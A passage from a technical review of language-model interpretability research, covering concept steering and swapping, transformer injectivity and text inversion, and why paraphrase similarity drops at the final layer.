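All four changes from steering with English words go in the intended direction, and Wu and colleagues call this steering consistently successful. But two of the changes are close to zero, and all four are smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which ranges from 0.022 to 0.040. With ten runs per condition, even the two larger changes are at most about 1.5 times their standard error. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a shared representation of sentiment.

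Their experiment with code had a much larger effect. In Python, "range(5)" and "range(0, 5)" produce the same numbers, but only the second includes the starting number. For 159 calls of the short form, the researchers took the difference between the output vectors of the English words "start" and "end" and added it to the hidden state of the opening parenthesis at layer 17 of Llama 2. When they scaled this difference by the most effective amount, the model wrote the long form in 67% of cases. It wrote "0" rather than the word "start", so later layers must have turned the English concept into suitable code.

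### Swapping concepts that the model can name

In July 2026, Anthropic published a more extensive set of interventions on its Claude models, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers first looked for directions in the hidden states that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer l, they measured how a small change in a hidden state affects the final hidden states of the same token and all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

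Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

Multiplying Jₗ by the model's output matrix gives one direction per vocabulary token at each layer. The logit lens instead uses the last layer's directions at every layer, which makes it unreliable in early layers.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, these directions reveal meaningful concepts from about 38% to 92% of depth. Earlier readings are mostly noise, and later ones mainly show the next token. The range includes the depths at which other models group translations by meaning. The method might fail to detect concepts in earlier layers, so the researchers also ran a test that doesn't depend on it. They replaced the embedding of a country name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and gradually changed the proportions. In the early layers the hidden state changed gradually too, but from about 38% of depth it tended to switch abruptly from one country to the other.

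To exchange two concepts, the researchers work out how strongly a hidden state h points along the direction of each. They then swap the two values and leave everything else unchanged. If V contains the two directions, V⁺ is its pseudoinverse and σ swaps two numbers, the new hidden state is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h

For example, if the two concepts correspond to the first two entries of h = (5, 1, 3), the result is (1, 5, 3).

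When researchers replaced the internal direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" as Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed the prompt about the animal that spins webs, the model answered "6" instead of "8", although the prompt names neither animal. Across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer directly, which makes it unlikely that the "ant" direction worked only because it already contained some of "6".

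One example connects these results with translation. Prompted in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model outputs the Chinese word for "big", and the English words "big" and "bigger" can be read from its middle layers. When the researchers replaced these words with "long" and "longer", the model output the Chinese word for "long". Later layers had therefore used a concept in its English form to choose a Chinese word. This is more direct evidence than the sentiment experiment, though it is a single example.

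### Information that is present but not used

The same researchers showed that a concept can be readable without affecting the task. They gave the model passages in a language such as Spanish, then replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" at the tokens of the question that followed. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, "Spanish" was about equally readable in all these tasks, so reading a concept from a hidden state doesn't show what the model uses it for.

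The directions also make up only a small part of each hidden state. In a further test with 90 questions, the researchers split the representation of an intermediate concept into a part made of up to 25 of the word directions, which accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer in 61% of cases, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. The latter figure fell to 6% when the researchers also kept the word directions at their original values.

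Depth profiles use neighbourhood similarity and the cosine, which compare whole vectors. Across the layers concerned, the word directions account for at most about 10% of the variance in the hidden states, so a similarity score mostly reflects the rest. Translations could be very similar for reasons that have little effect on the answer, or differ mainly in the small part that determines it.

Retraining experiments also show that the middle layers contain information that transfers between languages, but not that the original model uses it. Yang and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise harmful requests from the layer where meaning has its greatest lead, using only English, Chinese and Korean. They then trained the model to take the classifier's output into account. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful Swahili requests that succeeded fell from 56% to 13%, while standard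 safety training in the same three languages left it at 44% or more. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method worked less well when the classifier used a layer nearer the input or the output.

Tamo and colleagues retrained only the last two layers of Qwen3-32B. Before retraining, the model answered in the language of the question only 8% of the time when the instructions were in English. After retraining, it almost always did, and its accuracy on the exam questions rose from 61% to 74%. The earlier layers can therefore supply what the model needs to answer in several languages, and the final layers can be enough to control which language it writes in.

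### Why these experiments don't test English paraphrases

None of these interventions exchanged the hidden states of two English paraphrases. The researchers chose pairs that differ in language, concept or type of code because the output then shows whether the exchange had an effect. If they copied a hidden state from "The rules must be followed with care" into "We must carefully observe the rules", the model's answers to questions about the sentence should stay the same whether it used the copied state or ignored it.

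One way to avoid this problem is to copy the model's state for each paraphrase into its run on a third text with the opposite meaning, such as "We can happily ignore the rules", and then ask the model whether breaking the rules is allowed. If both paraphrases change the answer equally when copied at a middle layer but not at an early one, later layers treat the two middle-layer states as interchangeable. A sentence with nearly the same wording as a paraphrase but a different meaning would serve as a control.

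Deciding which tokens to exchange is harder, because a word such as "rules" has different context available in each sentence. Also, if the meaning is spread over many tokens and a researcher replaces only one, later tokens can still get the old meaning from the others.

Semantic centroids, the averages of a sentence's translations, could avoid the problem of matching tokens. A researcher could add the difference between two centroids to the hidden states of each paraphrase and check whether the model's answers change in the same way.

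## Does the final layer lose the meaning?

In DeepSeek-V3, the similarity of paraphrases clearly falls only at the last of the 61 layers. There are at least three possible explanations. The last layer may destroy the content that paraphrases share. It may keep this content in the hidden states but add so much else that the content no longer determines which sentences are close together. Or it may convert the content into a prediction of the next token. These explanations can overlap, since the prediction may be what outweighs the shared content. A better measure could still find this content if it is only outweighed, but not if the layer has destroyed it.

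### Can two texts end up with the same hidden state?

If a model gives two different texts exactly the same hidden state, it has lost the information that distinguishes them. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that decoder models almost always give different texts different final hidden states at the last token, a property called injectivity.

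The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length. The model must start from random parameters drawn from a continuous distribution and train by gradient descent for a finite number of steps. Its components must also be real-analytic, which roughly means that a power series describes them around every point. The activation functions in the feed-forward layers of most current models meet this condition, but the one in the original transformer, which sets negative entries to zero, does not.

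If a real-analytic function is not zero everywhere, it has zero probability of being zero at a randomly chosen point. For example, suppose a model had a single parameter θ and represented one text by θ² and another by θ. The two representations would be equal only if θ were 0 or 1, and a random draw from a continuous range has zero probability of being either value.

The proof applies this idea to a full transformer:

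1. Take two different texts and treat the squared distance between their final hidden states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic.
2. Find one setting of the parameters for which the distance isn't zero. If the texts differ in their last token, one can switch off the layers so that only the embedding and position remain. If they differ earlier, one can make an attention head concentrate on the first token that differs.
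3. The distance is therefore not zero everywhere, so random parameters give the two texts different hidden states with probability one. Since the number of possible texts is finite, this holds for all pairs at once.
4. A training step could only undo this by squeezing a large region of possible parameters onto the thin set. Gradient descent stretches and bends the space of parameters but doesn't flatten it, so the probability of a collision remains zero.

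Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the argument to each layer separately and to other smooth training methods, including Adam, which is commonly used for language models. He also points out that clipping or low-precision arithmetic during training can break the guarantee. It may therefore not hold for DeepSeek-V3, whose developers did much of the training in 8-bit precision. DeepSeek-V3 also switches abruptly between experts, so the proof would need to be extended to cover it.

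### Searching for collisions

The theorem treats hidden states as exact real numbers, but computers round them, so two different texts could still end up with the same stored values. To look for such cases, Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, other web pages and computer code through six models. They compared the last token's hidden state for about five billion pairs of texts and counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision. They found no collisions at any layer. The table gives the smallest distance between any two texts in three of the models.

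| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |

They then took the ten texts with the closest hidden states and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. For Gemma3-1B, this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision.

Hidden states get longer with depth, which increases all the distances between them, so the growing distances don't show that the last layer separates texts best. When von Strauss corrected for this in Llama 3 and Qwen models, the separation between the closest texts stayed roughly constant from layer to layer. He found no collisions in full precision or when he rounded the hidden states to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in deeper layers.

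Nikolaou and colleagues also showed how to recover the exact text from its hidden states. Their algorithm, SipIt, needs the hidden state of every token at one layer. It tries different first tokens until one produces the observed hidden state, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. In GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 texts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per text. With longer texts, recovery took only slightly more time from the last layer than from the first. Recovering a text from the last token's hidden state alone is possible in principle, but they leave finding an efficient method to future work.

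### Why unique hidden states don't make meaning readable

A representation can preserve every word of a sentence without putting sentences of similar meaning close together. Suppose someone gives each of 2,000 sentences a different random number. Anyone with the list can look up a sentence from its number, but the numbers are unrelated to meaning, so the neighbourhood similarity between the originals and their paraphrases would be about 0.

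The theorem also holds for a model with random parameters, before it has learned anything about language. It applies to paraphrases as much as to unrelated sentences, so "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care" always have different hidden states. The theorem doesn't measure how far apart these states are. SipIt finds only the words, by running the model repeatedly, and a reader then has to work out what they mean.

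The proof and the collision tests are strong evidence that the last layer still determines the text, so the meaning is not strictly destroyed. The meaning could still be lost in a weaker sense, if no simple method can extract it from that layer. This loss appears limited, since the best intermediate layer beat the last one by only 2% to 16% on average in benchmark tests by Skean and colleagues.

Researchers can also lose information when they process the model's hidden states. Clipping replaces different extreme values with the same one, and averaging can give two different sets of token vectors the same mean. The theorem doesn't cover either step. A low similarity score at the last layer could therefore be partly due to this processing.

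### Translations match better at the end than at the start

Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues found that in DeepSeek-V3, the nearest neighbours of English sentences from novels predicted those of the Italian versions better at the last layer than at the first. This held whether the researchers used the last token, concatenated several tokens or averaged them. If the last layer contained only language-specific information, the match should be about as poor there as in the first layer. The researchers suggest that the last layer must still contain some of the meaning from the central layers, because predicting the next token requires it.

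This supports the view that shared content survives but has less influence on distances. But it doesn't show that the content survives separately from the prediction. Two translations often lead to corresponding next words, such as "letter" and "lettera", so the predictions themselves could make the hidden states similar.

The match at the last layer is also weak by a stricter measure, neighbourhood overlap, which was only 0.031 for the last token and 0.035 for 20 concatenated tokens. Since the researchers had left out the final punctuation, the model usually had to predict a punctuation mark from the last token's hidden state, which requires little information about the sentence's meaning.

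### How a full stop can change a sentence's neighbours

The sentences in the paraphrase experiment seem to have the same property. The published examples have no full stop, so the model may well predict one after the last word. It would make the same prediction for many unrelated sentences, which could bring their final hidden states close together.

As a simplified example, suppose that a hidden state has one entry for the topic, which is the same for a sentence and its paraphrase. The last layer adds a second entry, which is 10 if a full stop is very likely to come next and 0 if the sentence could easily continue. This entry would be 0 for "We must carefully observe the rules", which could continue with "of the game", and 10 for "The rules must be followed with care", which sounds complete.

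| Original sentence | Topic | Full stop, original | Full stop, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| We must carefully observe the rules | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Every soldier obeyed the order yesterday | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| He wrote a long letter yesterday | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| A postcard came from her sister | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Before the last layer, topic alone determines which sentences are closest. The sentences about rules and orders are nearest neighbours, as are those about the letter and the postcard, and the same is true of their paraphrases. At the last layer, the original sentence about orders is closest to the one about the letter, because both sentences are probably finished. The original sentence about rules is 6 away from the one about the postcard but about 10 away from the one about orders. Among the paraphrases, the sentence about rules is closest to the one about the letter. No sentence still has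 the same nearest neighbour in both sets, but every topic can still be read from the first entry.

The full stop has this effect only because it is more likely after some sentences than others. If all eight entries were 10, the hidden states would move by the same amount and keep the same neighbours. A shared prediction can therefore explain the fall only if rewording changes its strength or changes which other tokens are likely.

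The real experiment averages the hidden states of three tokens per sentence, so other predictions matter too. In the original sentence about rules, the model has to predict "the" after "observe" and "rules" after "the". In the paraphrase, it has to predict "with" after "followed" and "care" after "with". The two averages therefore reflect predictions that have little in common, even though the sentences mean the same thing.

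Researchers could test the role of the full stop by using projection ablation to remove the direction in the final hidden states that raises the full stop's score. If the similarity of paraphrases then recovered, the model's prediction of a full stop would explain at least part of the fall.

### When contexts are grouped by the next word

There is a theoretical reason why predictions might replace meaning. Researchers who study classifiers have described an effect called neural collapse. If each input has exactly one correct label and all labels are equally common, long training tends to give inputs with the same label the same final representation. Inputs with different labels end up equally far apart, however similar they are. With K labels, the cosine between any two groups, measured from their common centre, is

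−1/(K − 1)

which is about −0.14 for eight labels.

A long text rarely occurs twice in the training data, so a language model usually sees only one correct next token for it. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, asked how models can learn similarities in meaning from such data. They trained small transformers on three artificial languages. In the simplest, each of 800 inputs consists of an identification number, a shade of a colour and a variant of a shape. For example, the correct output for "768, dark red, small circle" is the single token "red circle". The two colours and four shapes give eight possible outputs.

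One study compared the final hidden states with two ideal patterns. In the first, the similarity of two inputs depends on how many attributes they share, so a red circle is closer to a red square than to a blue star. In the second, similarity depends only on the output, so a red circle is equally far from the red square and the blue star. Early in training, the hidden states resembled the first pattern, in some models almost perfectly. After 10,000 passes through the data, they had moved towards the second, especially in the larger models.

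The collapse in this work therefore happens mainly during training, not from layer to layer. Zhao and colleagues also examined individual layers and found that the grouping by output was generally strongest near the end of the model. In the simplest language, similarities in colour and shape could persist in earlier and middle layers even as the final layer moved towards grouping by output. In the two more complex languages, which have subjects and verbs or nested phrases, the upper layers often reflected both the output and shared attributes. The researchers therefore reject a simple division into early layers for meaning and late layers for outputs.

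Large language models are also unlikely to reach full collapse. They are typically trained on most of their data only a few times, rather than thousands of times. A fully collapsed pattern with K outputs also requires roughly K entries per hidden state, while DeepSeek-V3 has 7,168 entries per hidden state and more than 120,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The toy languages show that training on the next token can push the final layer towards grouping texts by what follows them, but not how far this has happened in DeepSeek-V3.

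### Refining the prediction in the second half

More direct evidence comes from a large model, Llama 3.1 70B. Csordás and colleagues applied the logit lens to each layer and compared the five most likely tokens with the model's final five. The overlap began to rise sharply around the middle of the model, at about the depth where layers largely stop affecting later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half still changed the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier one. The late layers are therefore important, but mostly for predicting the next token. This agrees with the last two stages that Lad and colleagues propose, and with Anthropic's finding that readings from the last layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly show the next token.

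Csordás and colleagues also measured the cosine between what a layer adds and the residual stream it adds to, which gives some evidence on whether late layers erase content. A negative value suggests that the layer is removing existing information, and a positive value suggests that it is strengthening it. The values were negative in much of the first half of the model and positive in the second half, so the late layers seem to build on existing information rather than remove it. This evidence is rough, because a layer's cosine can be positive even if the layer removes a few features while strengthening many others.

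Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues found another sign of a late change in DeepSeek-V3. They tested how well the last token's nearest neighbours predict those of earlier tokens in the same texts. In the very first layers, the last token's neighbours did not predict those of a token five places before it. They predicted them best between about 60% and 90% of depth. One would expect this if the tokens of a sentence share much of its content up to that point, and each then mainly carries information about its own next token.

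### Why does similarity fall only at the very last layer?

Late layers can contribute to the prediction without making paraphrases less similar, as long as what they add doesn't dominate the distances between representations. In Llama 3.1 70B, their contributions stay small until the last few layers.

Distances can also respond abruptly to gradual changes. Suppose that differences in content have size c, differences in prediction have size p, and the two are perpendicular. The prediction's share of the squared distance is then

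p² / (c² + p²)

This is 10% when p is a third of c and 90% when p is three times c. A prediction could therefore develop over many layers with little effect on which sentences are neighbours, then largely determine them after one large addition. Acevedo and colleagues did not measure how much each layer of DeepSeek-V3 adds, so it is unclear whether this happens in that model.

The design of a transformer provides a further reason. Attention in each layer reads the hidden states that enter that layer, so a token's content can be useful to later tokens up to the point where it enters layer 61. After layer 61, no attention head reads the hidden state again, and its only remaining use is prediction. According to its technical report, DeepSeek-V3 learned to predict both the next token and the one after it from this state. However, this shows only that the model can change the hidden state completely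 in the last layer without removing content that later tokens need. It doesn't explain why, in Llama, the content stays dominant through the many earlier layers that have little effect on later tokens.

Acevedo and colleagues also compared the same short English sentences with their translations into six languages. The similarity curves closely followed the one for paraphrases, and translations were slightly more similar to the originals than paraphrases were. This makes it less likely that paraphrases stay similar for so long because they are in the same language. The earlier fall for translated novels may therefore come from the longer sentences or the larger number of tokens averaged, rather than from the change of language.

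### Before or after the final normalisation?

The fall could also depend on whether the researchers recorded the last hidden state before or after the final normalisation, the rescaling that precedes the output matrix. In many current models, this step divides the hidden state by its typical entry size and multiplies each entry by a learned weight:

h′ᵢ = gᵢ hᵢ / √(average of the squared entries of h)

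Acevedo and colleagues write that they took the vectors from the residual stream, which suggests a point before the final normalisation, but they don't specify this for the last layer. They ran Gemma3-12b with Hugging Face software, which by default applies that normalisation only to the last of the hidden states it returns. They used a different program, SGLang, for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2-7b.

The division alone would make no difference to a single token, because the researchers scale every vector to length 1, but the learned weights can change the cosine a lot. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8. Leaving out the division, weights of 1/3 and 1 turn them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. The normalisation can therefore make two vectors look unrelated just by rescaling their components.

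Normalisation can also change an average over several token vectors, because a very long vector dominates the average before normalisation but not after.

If the last point on the DeepSeek-V3 curve was recorded after normalisation, some or all of the fall may come from normalisation rather than layer 61. The fall would then be especially weak evidence that the model had lost the meaning, because the rescaling is largely reversible if none of its weights is close to zero. Comparing similarity scores from before and after normalisation would show how much of the fall comes from each step.

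Normalisation may also affect what a model learns. Zhao and colleagues studied a simplified model without attention that represents a text as a sum of learned vectors. When they scaled this sum to length 1 before the prediction, similarities in meaning appeared early in training and were later replaced by grouping by output. Without the scaling, the similarities in meaning remained at the end of training.

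### An earlier result from BERT

Work on paraphrases had already found a drop at the last layer before the current generation of models. In *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings*, Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2022) took 25,736 pairs of English phrases that people had rated for similarity from 1 to 5. They averaged BERT's vectors for each phrase, computed the cosine similarity of each pair and correlated it with the ratings. The table gives the rank correlations for the last two of BERT's 12 layers.

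| Average phrase length in words | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 2.5 to 4 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

In BERT's last layer, agreement with people fell by more than half for the shortest phrases but reached its highest value in any layer for the longest. The last layer therefore doesn't represent meaning worse in general. Burdick and colleagues note that longer phrases give the model more context, which could help explain the difference.

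The sentences in the DeepSeek-V3 experiment have six to ten words, so they are closer in length to the phrases for which BERT showed no drop. BERT's last layer also has a different task, which is to fill in missing words. The drop for short phrases may also come from the measure. Burdick and colleagues used cosines without correcting for vector entries with unusually large values, and Timkey and van Schijndel had found that a similar late decline for single words disappeared once all entries counted equally.
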